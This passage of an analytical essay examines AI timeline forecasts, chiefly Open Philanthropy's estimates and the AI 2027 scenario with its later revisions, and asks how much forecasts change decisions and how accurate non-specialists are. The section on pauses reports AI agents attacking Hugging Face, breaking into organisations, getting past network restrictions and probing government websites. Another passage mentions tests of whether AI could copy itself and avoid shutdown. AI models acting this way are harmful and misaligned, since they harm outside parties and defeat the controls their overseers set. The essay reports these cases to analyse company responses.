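The 2016 posts are the best evidence for the defence, because Karnofsky wrote them at the time and said that the chance of an early arrival affected his priorities. They also came four years before Cotra's report, so the report can't have caused the original decision. But they show only that a 10% chance influenced how he ranked the cause, and Yudkowsky does not think that conceding a 10% chance was enough.

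A commenter who oversaw the foundation's AI risk work from 2016 to 2022, evidently Karnofsky, added that he had spent much time asking what to fund if only ten, five or three years remained. This is his own later account, and grant records showing which scenario each project was meant for would be much stronger evidence.

If one commenter is right, the foundation's treatment of MIRI may have depended more on reputation than on when it expected transformative AI. The commenter had heard that academics dismissed MIRI as cranks and that the foundation feared for its own credibility. The commenter also said that the foundation had considered between $500,000 and $1.5 million for one MIRI grant and chose the lowest amount because of the signal it would send. However, people who expected AI soon might have worried less about appearances.

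Two other people gave evidence that earlier dates were common among people the foundation knew. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* on the Effective Altruism Forum, Toby Ord described an exercise he ran in 2017 at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Eight people drew their probability distributions without seeing each other's, and their medians ranged from 2024 to 2079, with 2034 in the middle. The philosopher William MacAskill recalled that close advisers to the foundation's staff had expected AI in 10 to 20 years. This evidence counts against the claim that effective altruists in Oxford all expected AI late. Yudkowsky's question remains open, because neither man said these people controlled the foundation's grants.

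Yudkowsky suspected a subtler influence, that researchers tell a funder what it wants to hear. The former grantee recalled a staff member refusing to share an opinion so that grantees would not adopt it. Yudkowsky also complained about forecasters who, when hired by a funder, gave AI only a 1% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. If he meant the large forecasting tournament of 2022, the timing doesn't fit his suspicion well. Open Philanthropy says that it gave no money specifically for the tournament, which ended that October, and that in December it recommended $6.3 million for the organisers' future research. The organisers might still have hoped for a grant, but most forecasters who had no reason to please the foundation were also underestimating AI.

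### Were the decisions justified?

The 2016 decision did not require much confidence in the forecast. Karnofsky was committing mainly staff time, planned to review the choice after about a year, and preferred work that would be useful across many scenarios, such as helping more people to study the risks. He also thought the stakes were higher than in any other cause the foundation had considered. Given those stakes and the small commitment, even a 5% chance might have been enough to justify the decision.

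The decisions of 2020 to 2022 are harder to defend with the same argument, because by then the question was how much to spend and how fast. A funder whose median forecast was 2030 would have had less time to build a field than one whose median was 2050. The shortage of good projects limited what money alone could do, and the former grantee remembered few that were ready for funding in 2020. But an earlier forecast would have been a reason to try harder to create them.

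Karnofsky argues that the foundation would often have done worse by following the advice of people with the shortest timelines. Many of them wanted more money for technical research and less for policy, and some wanted the foundation to give money away as quickly as it could. He may be right about that advice, but the foundation could also have responded to an earlier date by expanding its policy work.

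Public estimates also affected people who never applied for a grant. Yudkowsky compares the foundation to a well-dressed passenger on a sinking ship who calmly announces a 10% chance that it will sink within a week, just as a few other passengers are starting to listen to the call for the lifeboats. Whether such an announcement does harm depends on what its audience already believes. A respected funder's estimate of 10% would tend to lower the estimate of a reader who had thought the chance was 50%, but in 2016 far more readers thought it was around 1%, and the funder's figure would tend to raise their estimates.

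## AI timelines and the choices of careers, grants and policy, 2025 and 2026

Open Philanthropy's estimates mostly reached people who already thought about AI risk. AI 2027, a scenario that five authors published in April 2025, reached a much wider public. In it, a fictional company called OpenBrain fully automates its programming in early 2027 and builds superintelligence (AI much better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks) by the end of that year. In one of the two endings, the AI kills everyone. The authors moved their forecasts later over about the next year, then moved them earlier again during most of 2026.

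### The title year and the forecast

Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, had worked at OpenAI. Eli Lifland had an excellent record in forecasting competitions, Thomas Larsen had worked on AI safety and policy, and Romeo Dean was studying computer science. Scott Alexander, who trained as a psychiatrist, rewrote much of the text. The group probably knew more about forecasting than most AI engineers, but less about building AI systems.

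In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland recalls that the story's dates were close to Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing. By publication, Kokotajlo's median had moved to 2028. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander explains that the team kept 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's most likely single year, and because changing it would have been annoying. The other authors had medians in the later 2020s or early 2030s. Alexander suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning the authors saw roughly a one-in-five chance of things moving at least that quickly.

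The dates depended on when a company would have a superhuman coder, which AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* defines as an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, but much faster and more cheaply. The team estimated this in two ways. The first method extended the trend in AI "time horizons", as measured by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, until they were long enough for a superhuman coder. An AI's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The second method forecast when AI would reach the top score on a set of AI research tasks, then added time for each remaining difference between those tasks and real work.

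The two methods gave medians of 2027 and 2028. Lifland's own median was 2030, because he thought the model might contain errors or leave something out.

### The main technical criticism

A physicist writing under a pseudonym published the most detailed critique in June 2025. It concentrated on the assumption that time horizons might grow faster than exponentially, with each doubling taking 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes five months, the second takes 4.5 and the third about 4. However many doublings there are, together they take no more than

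5 / (1 − 0.9) = 50 months.

The time horizon therefore becomes infinite in just over four years, even if today's AI can do only tasks that take a person a few seconds. Under this assumption, the predicted date depends largely on the shape of the curve and hardly at all on current measurements. The critic also found that a graph the team had circulated did not show a typical run of its model.

The authors apologised for the graph, dropped one of their arguments for faster-than-exponential growth, and agreed that the research tasks might not belong in the model. They kept the assumption that growth would be faster than exponential, partly because someone who can manage a month-long project already has most of the skills needed for a two-month one. That is a reasonable argument for some acceleration, but not for any particular rate. The corrected model still gave a substantial chance of superhuman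 coders by 2027.

### Later, then earlier

AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists Kokotajlo's and Lifland's past median forecasts for the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Kokotajlo's median was around 2070 in 2018, 2030 by late 2020 and 2027 by the end of 2022. Lifland's was 2060 in 2021, when his views were close to Karnofsky's, and 2035 by mid-2024. He attributes the last part of that change partly to spending time around people with shorter timelines, which is a form of deference.

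| Date | Kokotajlo's median for AGI | Lifland's median for AGI | Main reasons given |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | Models behind AI 2027 |
| July and August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 | Corrections to the model, less progress than expected |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 | New model |
| April 2026 | About 1.5 years earlier | About 1.5 years earlier | Faster growth in time horizons |
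| August 2026 | Slightly earlier | Slightly earlier | Better data and two new methods |

The changes of summer 2025 came partly from new evidence. When Kokotajlo moved his forecast to the end of 2029, he endorsed an analysis by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025). *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* reports that time horizons had doubled about every 135 days that year, compared with 185 days in 2024. Progress had sped up, but Greenblatt had thought it might speed up much more, with time horizons reaching eight hours by August. A forecaster who had expected such a jump was right to move to a later date, but someone who had projected the old trend should have moved to an earlier one on the same data.

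The change in timelines in winter 2025–26 came largely from a new model. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the old model had, mainly because the team now expected AI to speed up research less before that point. Kokotajlo's AGI median moved by only about a year between August and January, and Lifland's by about two. Lifland had already been discounting the old model, so its correction gave him less reason to change his forecast.

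Newspapers made the delay look larger than it was. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that the authors now expected autonomous coding in the early 2030s "as opposed to 2027". But 2027 was the year they had considered most likely, while the new dates were medians. Between April 2025 and January 2026, Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI moved later by about two and a half years, and Lifland's by about three and a half.

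The forecasts moved earlier again in April 2026. According to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder", an AI that a leading company would rather keep than all its human programmers, moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. After METR revised its measurements and tested new models, he cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, so ten further doublings would take 40 months instead of 55.

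He also lowered his requirement for an automated coder from handling three-year tasks to handling one-year tasks, both at an 80% success rate, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That removes about 1.6 doublings, or six months at the new rate, roughly a third of the total change in his date. Lifland did not lower his requirement, but his date moved at least as far, so the measurements alone could justify a considerable revision.

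Opus 4.6 also changed Ajeya Cotra's forecast. In January 2026 Cotra, by then at METR, predicted that the longest time horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks METR estimated Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, compared with about five for a model released ten weeks earlier. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) concluded that her forecast had been much too conservative, though she noted that the model's true time horizon could be anywhere from 5.3 to 66 hours. Her revision and Kokotajlo's shared a source, so they should not count as two independent signs that AI was coming sooner.

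### Three methods that agree

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project added two more ways to date the automated coder, one based on AI companies' revenue and one on how much AI speeds up their programmers. The second is easy to reproduce. Kokotajlo estimated that AI doubled programmers' speed, that the gain above normal speed doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to a 20-fold speed-up. The gain has to grow from 1 to 19, so the time needed is

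5 × log₂(19) ≈ 21 months,

which gives about May 2028. The result depends heavily on today's speed-up, which nobody has measured well. Anthropic's employees reported a fourfold gain, while a METR experiment found only 1.04 to 1.2, a range METR itself thought too low. Starting from 1.2 would move the date a year later.

Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods independently gave almost the same answer. But the same few people chose the inputs for all three, and they acknowledged they might have unconsciously favoured numbers that confirmed their existing views. The agreement deserves some weight, but far less than agreement among three separate teams would.

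The group also changed what it was forecasting. From August, its dates assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government intervention to slow it down. Some authors had already been assuming this and others had not thought much about it, so any difference from earlier forecasts may be partly due to the change in definition.

### Grading the scenario

AI 2027 contained dated predictions, so its team could check them. *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) concluded in February that progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. By August the team put it at 70% to 90%. New data explains part of the rise, but they had also removed some older predictions from the calculation.

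A single percentage hides large differences between the predictions. The newsletter Second Thoughts pointed out that the authors' estimate of how much AI was speeding up research was only 17% of what they had predicted, and that benchmark scores and data-centre construction accounted for most of the 65%. One of the authors replied that AI companies' revenue had since exceeded the scenario's forecast. Revenue is good evidence that AI is useful, but the scenario's rapid finish depends on AI accelerating AI research, so the low figure for research mattered more. The authors attributed that figure partly to having overestimated the speed-up at the start of the scenario. They also found no sign that China had combined its AI projects under state direction, which the scenario had predicted for mid-2026.

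### The revision of November 2026

The largest revision followed a METR report on Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. Four METR researchers had spent 11 weeks at the company. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as in earlier years, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. They guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration.

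Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, translated this into a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI, which meant events were running five months ahead of AI 2027. In August, their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of a figure that high below 4%. They now expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed development. By this they meant an AI that a company would prefer to the best human research team working without AI. Kokotajlo had previously put the chance of such an AI arriving before 2029 at 50%. Individual authors put the chance of AGI before 2028 at between 35% and 65%.

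Simple extrapolations mostly gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. When the authors kept only the runs of their full model that matched the 1.7-fold figure, the median date was February 2027. They published quickly because they thought the matter was urgent, and warned that the modelling might contain errors.

The evidence justified moving the forecast earlier, but the February 2027 result assumes that 1.7 is an accurate measurement. At the bottom of METR's range, an overall acceleration of 1.3 would imply only about 1.2 due to AI, which would have surprised the forecasters much less. A forecaster whose own model gave a figure of 1.7 less than a 4% chance should suspect that the true figure is somewhat lower.

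Outsiders also can't check most of the data. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Anthropic redacted the most important evidence as proprietary. OpenAI released richer data on its own research that month and found that its rate of progress had increased only slightly on a similar measure. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that work inside OpenAI and Google is far messier than the benchmarks. He also argues that the length of real tasks OpenAI's systems can handle grew much more slowly from June to October than AI 2027 or METR's trend implied. He used little or no data from Anthropic, which had not released comparable figures, so the two companies may really have been progressing at different rates.

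In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with the direction of the revisions but put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He thought many people were belatedly accepting what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for months. If so, the size of their revisions reflects their earlier distrust of the companies as well as METR's findings.

### Decisions that followed short timelines

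In March 2025 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, announced that it would concentrate on helping people make the arrival of AGI go well. One reason it gave was that companies could plausibly build AGI by 2030. Because it stated this reason when it made the decision, there is fairly strong evidence that forecasts influenced the change. AI 2027 can't have been the cause, because that scenario came out about two weeks later. The organisation had ranked AI among its top problems for years, so short timelines more likely affected how much attention it gave other causes than which cause it put first.

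The evidence about funders is much weaker. A participant in an online debate reported discussing human intelligence enhancement, which would take decades to produce results, with more than five funders or people close to them. The participant said all of them dismissed it because AI timelines were short. This is one person's summary of private conversations, and funders may also cite short timelines to politely refuse a project they dislike.

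The newsletter Multiplier, which published *Timelines to what?*, gives threefold weight to work before 2029, based on a 2024 internal survey at "CG", evidently Coefficient Giving. The foundation's staff had therefore considered how much more early work might matter, but the survey does not show that any grant changed.

For individual careers, most of the evidence comes from people describing their own choices. The *Multiplier* post's author is on a four-year leave from a master's degree and probably won't return. That fits the post's conclusion, but the leave began before the post appeared, and an interesting job alone can keep someone away from university. Toby Ord's account in the Forethought essay is more convincing because he admits a mistake. He hesitated to write *The Precipice*, his book on existential risk, because AGI might be too close. After it came out, he thought there was no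 time for another book, but he now considers that argument much weaker than he did.

Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, a Romanian report based on The Guardian, says that the American vice president, JD Vance, "appeared" to refer to the scenario in May 2025 while discussing an AI arms race with China. That suggests he or his staff knew of the scenario. The report doesn't connect it with any decision, and someone worried about a race could as easily conclude that America should speed up as that it should slow down.

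In 2025, when forecasters pushed back their dates for AGI, few people or organizations visibly reversed their plans. 80,000 Hours had little reason to reverse its decision, because AGI by 2030 was still plausible even after Kokotajlo's median moved to the end of 2030. The AI Futures Project continued to argue that the world should prepare for AGI to arrive early. Ord did reconsider whether to write a book, but he had changed his view of how to plan under uncertainty, and he did not attribute this to later forecasts. Some choices are also hard to undo, since someone who left a degree for a job may have built a career by the time the forecasts change.

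### Pauses that followed incidents

Between July and September 2026, AI companies paused some of their work, which 15 months of debate about AI 2027 had not led them to do. OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It later paused one kind of training of its latest models for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) records that its largest planned training run of this kind stayed on hold until 28 August.

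Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests. It reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had halted outside cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. OpenAI paused again in September. The Press Trust of India traced that pause to an agent that got past network restrictions on 20 September, while the Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed American government websites during the summer.

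The companies responded within weeks of discovering a specific failure, and in several cases they stopped the kind of work in which it had occurred. This is strong evidence that the incidents prompted the pauses. A general belief that AGI was near would not explain why OpenAI restarted a large training run in August and then stopped tool use by its most capable models in late September.

Assessments of future danger also had some influence. On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra would reach the company's "critical" level of cyber capability, and it paused any internal work on the model that did not meet stricter controls. OpenAI was judging what one model could do, rather than when AGI would arrive. Forecasts may also have helped indirectly, since companies had written rules for dangerous capabilities before any model had them. But the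 incidents made the danger specific enough for managers to know which work to stop.

### Planning for early and late arrival

In the same essay, Ord argues that people should plan for a wide range of dates. His own median for transformative AI is 2038, with an 80% interval from three to 100 years away. He wants governments to do more to prepare for an early arrival. But if transformative AI arrives in 2035, different companies may lead, China may make its own advanced chips, and the public may demand regulation that seems impossible today. Work closely tailored to current politics would then lose much of its value.

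The results of slow projects can also compound. In 2009, Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to charity. More than 10,000 people have joined since. An organisation that grows like that may have achieved little after three years.

Multiplier gives extra weight to early scenarios because few people are working on the problem yet, and because useful work is easier to choose when the leading companies, technical methods and politicians are already known. With these weights, the years before 2029 account for 44% of the total importance.

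This argument applies more strongly to research than to training. Researchers whose work is aimed at 2040 have to guess what AI will look like, whereas a person with a degree can adapt to whatever happens. The post's author also doubts that the field is far from the right balance, so the author and Ord may disagree less about the overall portfolio than their advice to individuals suggests.

The November forecasts make it harder to avoid choosing which dates to plan around, because that choice can reverse a decision. Suppose a book would take five years to write, would be worthless if transformative AI or AGI arrived first, and would otherwise be worth twice as much as the writer's best quick project. Ord gives transformative AI about a one-in-five chance of arriving within five years, so the book keeps 80% of its expected value and is still worth 1.6 times as much as the quick project. If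 the chance of AGI before 2028 is 65%, the book keeps at most 35% of its value and is worth no more than 0.7 times as much as the quick project.

Mowshowitz rejects any plan that would take too long if the crucial events come in 2027, and any plan that would fail with no fallback if they come later. Few single projects pass both tests, so his advice is easier for a foundation to follow than for one person, because a foundation can fund emergency work and a doctoral programme at the same time.

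Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, prefers plans that work on any timeline and thinks most of the effort spent on timelines is wasted. She has seen people abandon projects that might peak in 2029 and spend months looking for faster ones that turn out to be worse. One person replied that timeline research has persuaded people in government to take AI seriously, and that a better forecast of when the important decisions will be made would help people choose between projects.

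## How often forecasts change decisions, and how accurate non-specialists are

Well-known cases can't show whether Holly Elmore is right that people waste most of the effort they put into AI timelines. People remember the missile gap and New Madrid because something happened after the forecast. Suppose governments and companies receive 1,000 forecasts in a year, and five of them change a decision. If a historian finds all five and adds five famous forecasts that changed nothing, half the forecasts in the collection will have changed a decision, though the true rate is one in 200.

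Measuring how often forecasts change decisions would require a list of forecasts drawn up by someone who did not yet know which ones had changed a decision. Such lists are rare, so most of the evidence comes from people who fund or sell forecasts, and from a few experiments on officials.

### The funding dispute of April 2026

In April 2026 Marcus Abramovitch argued that effective altruists should stop paying for forecasting. He had been the top-ranked forecaster on the prediction platform Manifold for about a year and had won a five-figure sum betting on real-money markets. He estimated that the movement had spent nearly $100 million and thousands of years of people's time on forecasting, but he couldn't name a forecast that had led to a demonstrably better decision about anything the funders cared about. Other charities could cite hundreds of millions of hens out of cages, or about 200,000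 lives saved from malaria.

He also noted that most of the money had gone to platforms and tools. He argued that if forecasts were so useful, funders would mostly pay teams to answer important questions. He thought forecasting had survived because it is an enjoyable game that makes its players feel productive.

The chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which runs forecasting tournaments and expert panels, replied that he shared many of these concerns, but said FRI had informed AI companies' safety policies, advised senior American national security officials and helped government agencies with their research. He could give few details, because most of this work was confidential. He thought the fair comparison was with think tanks, whose benefits are also hard to count.

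FRI's confidential examples deserve little weight from outsiders, as do any forecaster's own claims of influence. FRI has shown its case studies to its funders. Their opinion deserves more weight, though if they found the work useless they would have to admit that funding it was a mistake. FRI's chief executive also listed citations in newspapers and official reports, but these show only that people noticed the research.

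Forecasts that influence decisions can also make them worse. One critic thought the experienced forecasters in an FRI tournament had put the risk of human extinction from AI far too low, and that FRI's advice might therefore have made the companies' policies worse. FRI's chief executive replied that the advice mostly concerned biological and cyber risks, on which these forecasters and specialists had tended to agree.

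### The tournament and the call for proposals

One of FRI's examples is public enough to check. In 2022, its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought specialists and experienced forecasters together to debate the chances of global catastrophe. FRI's chief executive says FRI was told that the results partly inspired Open Philanthropy to invite proposals for better tests of AI.

In November 2023, Open Philanthropy called for tests of whether AI agents, which can use tools such as a web browser to pursue a goal, could do difficult and consequential work. It argued that existing tests could not settle disputes about what AI would soon be able to do, because most of them consisted only of self-contained questions.

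In a note supporting this argument, Open Philanthropy reports that the most worried third of the tournament's participants gave a median 7.5% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the least worried third gave 0.01%. Yet both groups expected the best AI of 2030 to score about 87% on MATH, a test of competition mathematics, and about 89% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. If both groups expect the same score, that score has a likelihood ratio of 1, so seeing it gives neither group a reason to move toward the other's view.

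In a follow-up study, the two groups did disagree about whether testers would conclude by 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The worried group gave this a 28.3% chance and the sceptics gave it 1%, so a "yes" would favour the worried group's view by about 28 to 1, and a "no" the sceptics' by about 1.4 to 1. This is a good reason to pay for tests of such abilities.

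FRI's claim passes the hoop test, since the tournament ended a year before the call and the staff who wrote the call had clearly read the results. But Open Philanthropy also had reasons to issue the call that did not depend on the tournament. AI had just improved surprisingly fast, and researchers on all sides increasingly agreed that the existing tests were inadequate. The foundation was also unusually receptive to the results because it had already backed the organisers' research. It would probably have issued a similar call anyway, perhaps with a weaker argument.

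The call led to $25 million in grants. If the tournament raised the chance of the call by ten percentage points, we can credit it with $2.5 million of that, minus the good the money would have done elsewhere. The foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, gave another $2 million through a companion call, part of it for an expert panel to forecast AI's abilities and economic effects.

According to Coefficient Giving's *Capability evaluations are not on track for the role they are expected*, British and American government institutes used some of the new tests the grants funded, including a cybersecurity test called Cybench, to examine AI models before their release. It is less clear whether the grants did more good than harm, because better tests can also help companies build more capable AI. Open Philanthropy had considered that risk and judged the benefits to be larger.

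The tournament was useful here mainly because it showed where people disagreed, and Open Philanthropy did not need to know whether the 87% forecast was accurate.

### Why organisations don't use the forecasts they buy

The founder of Cultivate Labs, which sells forecasting software, has worked with more than 150 companies, government agencies and think tanks over 20 years. The founder says that clients cancelled because too few employees took part or because managers did not use the predictions, never because the software was poor or the predictions were inaccurate. A manager who acts on a forecast that a product will be late may have to admit a mistake or give up some control over the decision.

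The account deserves some weight because it is awkward for a seller to admit that customers don't use what they buy. It is also one of the few that starts from a list of clients rather than from successes. But a client that leaves may give its supplier a polite reason, and suppliers like to think that their product works. The account also doesn't include a count of how many decisions changed.

Another obstacle is that senior officials often don't know which risks to ask about, according to a former British Treasury adviser who now runs the Swift Centre, which holds forecasting workshops for government teams. The adviser also reports that a minister's office may send back a briefing as too technical if it includes a percentage, and that officials benefit more from discovering that two people in a meeting have forecasts 40 percentage points apart than from a slightly more accurate number.

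A third author, who is paid to help organisations think about the future, argues that most forecasters start work after someone else has decided what matters. For example, a shareholder in a company that is for sale may care less about which bidder wins than about how each result would affect the share price. The author recommends that decision-makers build their own model of the situation, and quotes a forecaster who had worked in Downing Street during the pandemic. The forecaster recalled Dominic Cummings saying that some of the most useful material he received explained how things worked and contained no forecasts.

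All three authors recommend roughly what they sell, so their descriptions of the problem are more credible than their solutions. With little effort, leaders could try one of the software founder's suggestions and agree in advance how a forecast will change their decision.

Public forecasts about AI often have even less bearing on decisions. In *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI*, Sempere gives the example of a tournament that asked how many papers on language processing would appear online by 2030. It's hard to think of anyone who would act differently after learning the answer. Sempere, a member of the forecasting group Samotsvety, would rather ask whether a particular safety research programme will succeed, but concedes that such questions may be harder to judge clearly.

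### Experiments on officials

Experiments can measure influence on decisions without relying on anyone's account of it. The best ones gave officials research results rather than forecasts, but they still show how people in government respond to outside evidence.

Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021), in *How Research Affects Policy*, studied 1,818 Brazilian mayors who were due to attend a convention in 2016. They invited 881, chosen at random, to a 45-minute talk on research showing that reminder letters make people more likely to pay their taxes. Of those invited, 37.9% came. When the researchers contacted the municipalities 15 to 24 months later, 32% of the control group were sending such letters. Attending the talk raised that share by 10 percentage points.

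Most of the invited mayors stayed away, so 100 invitations led to only about four extra municipalities sending letters. If the mayors who came would otherwise have behaved like the control group, about 42 in every 100 of them later sent letters, and the speaker could easily have claimed credit for all 42, although only 10 did so because of the talk.

These were favourable conditions for changing a policy. The letters were cheap and simple, and an organisation the mayors trusted had arranged the talk. The talk may also have worked partly by reminding mayors about unpaid taxes. There is seldom such an easy way to act on a forecast that a technology will arrive in 2035.

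In a second experiment, 764 Brazilian officials estimated how much a programme for young children would improve test scores. Hjort and colleagues then offered them the result of a real study. On average, officials gave up lottery tickets worth about $36 to see a result, and moved their estimates part of the way towards it. About a quarter did not change their estimates. The Americans who saw recession forecasts had also moved their estimates only part of the way towards what they were shown.

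How far someone should move depends on how precise the new evidence is. For a Bayesian with a bell-shaped range of estimates, the rule is

new estimate = old estimate + k × (study result − old estimate), where k = V₁ / (V₁ + V₂).

V₁ is the variance of the person's own estimate and V₂ is the variance of the study's. If the two are equal, k is a half and the person should move halfway to the study's estimate. If the study's variance is four times the person's, k is a fifth and the person should move a fifth of the way.

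Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, surveyed people at World Bank and Inter-American Development Bank workshops. Of 526 eligible people, 162 completed the survey during breaks. Participants assigned probabilities to the possible effects of a programme, saw results with different averages and margins of error, and then assigned probabilities again. They paid too little attention to the margins of error and changed their estimates more after good results than after bad ones. Their final ranges were 31% narrower than Bayesian updating would have produced. Hjort and colleagues had found little sign that officials favoured good news, but their test was not very precise.

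Vivalt and Coville did not test dates, but if officials also give little weight to the precision of dates, a forecast of 2035 "give or take 15 years" will influence them almost as much as one of 2035 "give or take two". People in the study paid more attention to precision when they saw the number of people in a study instead of a margin of error. The researchers at the workshops were not significantly less biased than the policymakers, so technical training may not be enough to prevent this mistake.

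Officials also care about who gives the advice. *Local Knowledge, Formal Evidence, and Policy Decisions* (Vivalt, Coville and KC, 2024) reports an experiment in which policymakers chose between programmes to raise school enrolment. They would accept an estimated effect 5.4 percentage points smaller if a local expert recommended the programme. Most such programmes raise enrolment by less than 5.4 points.

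### Generalists against specialists

The best-known evidence about outside forecasters comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who later co-founded FRI. Hickman's *How Not To Predict The Future* recounts that in 1984 Tetlock began asking officials, journalists, academics and informed laypeople for probabilities of political events. In 2005 he reported that the experts had forecast poorly. His team, the Good Judgment Project, later entered a tournament run by a research arm of the American intelligence agencies, and won the first two years so easily that the organizers cancelled the rest. The most accurate 2% or so of participants became known as superforecasters.

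The evidence that amateurs beat experts is weaker than summaries of this work often suggest. The 1984 study did not compare experts with superforecasters, and the tournament showed only that Tetlock's team did better than its rivals. In other studies, superforecasters' combined forecasts were more accurate than those of intelligence analysts, but Hickman notes that researchers dispute whether this was due to how the forecasts were combined. A better method of averaging can make one group look more accurate even if its members are no better at forecasting.

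Knowing a subject well can still make a person's forecasts about it worse. Hickman, who works for FRI, describes Marc Koehler, a former American diplomat who had spent years on China. Koehler became a superforecaster but did badly on questions about China and better on questions about Africa, where he had never worked. This is one man's experience, though Hickman says many superforecasters with a specialism report something similar.

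Hickman also admits a mistake that she might have avoided by trusting arithmetic less. In September 2022 she listed the ways Xi Jinping might stop leading the Chinese Communist Party by the end of the year, gave each a small probability, and concluded that he had a 72% chance of staying. He stayed, and the average forecast on the same platform had been 94%.

### The record on AI

Both specialists and generalists have often predicted lower test scores for AI than it achieved. FRI's chief executive says he has been "underwhelmed" by how well typical experts and superforecasters predict these scores. His institute depends on such forecasts, so the admission is credible.

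People who follow AI closely have done better, but not on everything. Around the end of 2024, 421 people answered a survey about what AI would achieve by the end of 2025. According to Epoch AI, which analysed the results with the survey's organisers, 73% had some professional or academic experience in AI, though most of those had five years or less. Half expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every job better and more cheaply than people.

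| Question | Value given at the time | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, AI research problems (human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, everyday computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
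| Americans who call technology the country's main problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

The forecasts of test scores were fairly good, except for Cybench. The forecast for SWE-bench Verified was too high, but flaws in the test may partly explain the error. OpenAI later audited 138 of the test's 500 problems and found that at least 59.4% of those had checks that reject correct answers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. Those problems make up about 16% of the whole test, so an AI that had not seen the answers in training would have struggled to score much above 84%.

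The revenue forecast was the most surprising failure, because the forecasters expected AI to advance quickly. The starting figure was partly out of date, and the true one was about $6.4 billion. But even tripling the true figure would have given only $19.2 billion.

People who expected human-level machines by 2030 did about as well on the survey as people who expected them later, so accuracy in predicting next year's test scores is little help in deciding whose date to believe. Ajeya Cotra ranked third among the survey's 421 participants, but by early 2026 she had concluded that another of her AI forecasts was much too conservative.

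Sempere suggests that skilled generalists might underestimate AI because they may learn from short-term questions to expect little change, and tournaments may reward them for it. Suppose a disaster has a 2% chance of happening each year, and one forecaster says 2% every year while another says 0%. There is an 82% chance that ten years will pass without the disaster, and the second forecaster will then have the better record despite being wrong about the risk.

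### When outsiders have an advantage

Outside forecasters have done best on political questions with clear answers that arrive within a year or two. They can practise on such questions and learn from their mistakes, and most of the relevant information is public. They can also have an advantage when specialists have become attached to one account of events.

Non-specialists have less of an advantage when the important evidence is private or technical. An outsider can extrapolate from an AI company's published test scores, but employees can also see how the next model is performing. Deep knowledge also seems to help with long-range forecasts about technology. Sempere quotes a review of futurists' predictions by the writer Dan Luu, who found that the more accurate futurists knew their subject thoroughly and studied their own past errors. Those who applied one or two big ideas to every subject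 usually did badly, whether or not the ideas were right.

Generalists' methods are also less reliable when nobody can check the answer for decades. Hickman estimated the chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe by breaking the question into steps and multiplying the probabilities. One plausible set of steps gave her 16.1% and another gave 1.7%.

Experts' long-range record is not much better established. In Tetlock's early research, their accuracy fell towards chance for forecasts about five years ahead. Sempere also cites a 2023 study in which experts who forecast slow political changes 25 years ahead had a Brier score of 0.07. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Zero is therefore perfect, and always answering 50% gives 0.25. But if the events happened 7.6%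 of the time, someone who answered 7.6% to every question would also have scored 0.07.
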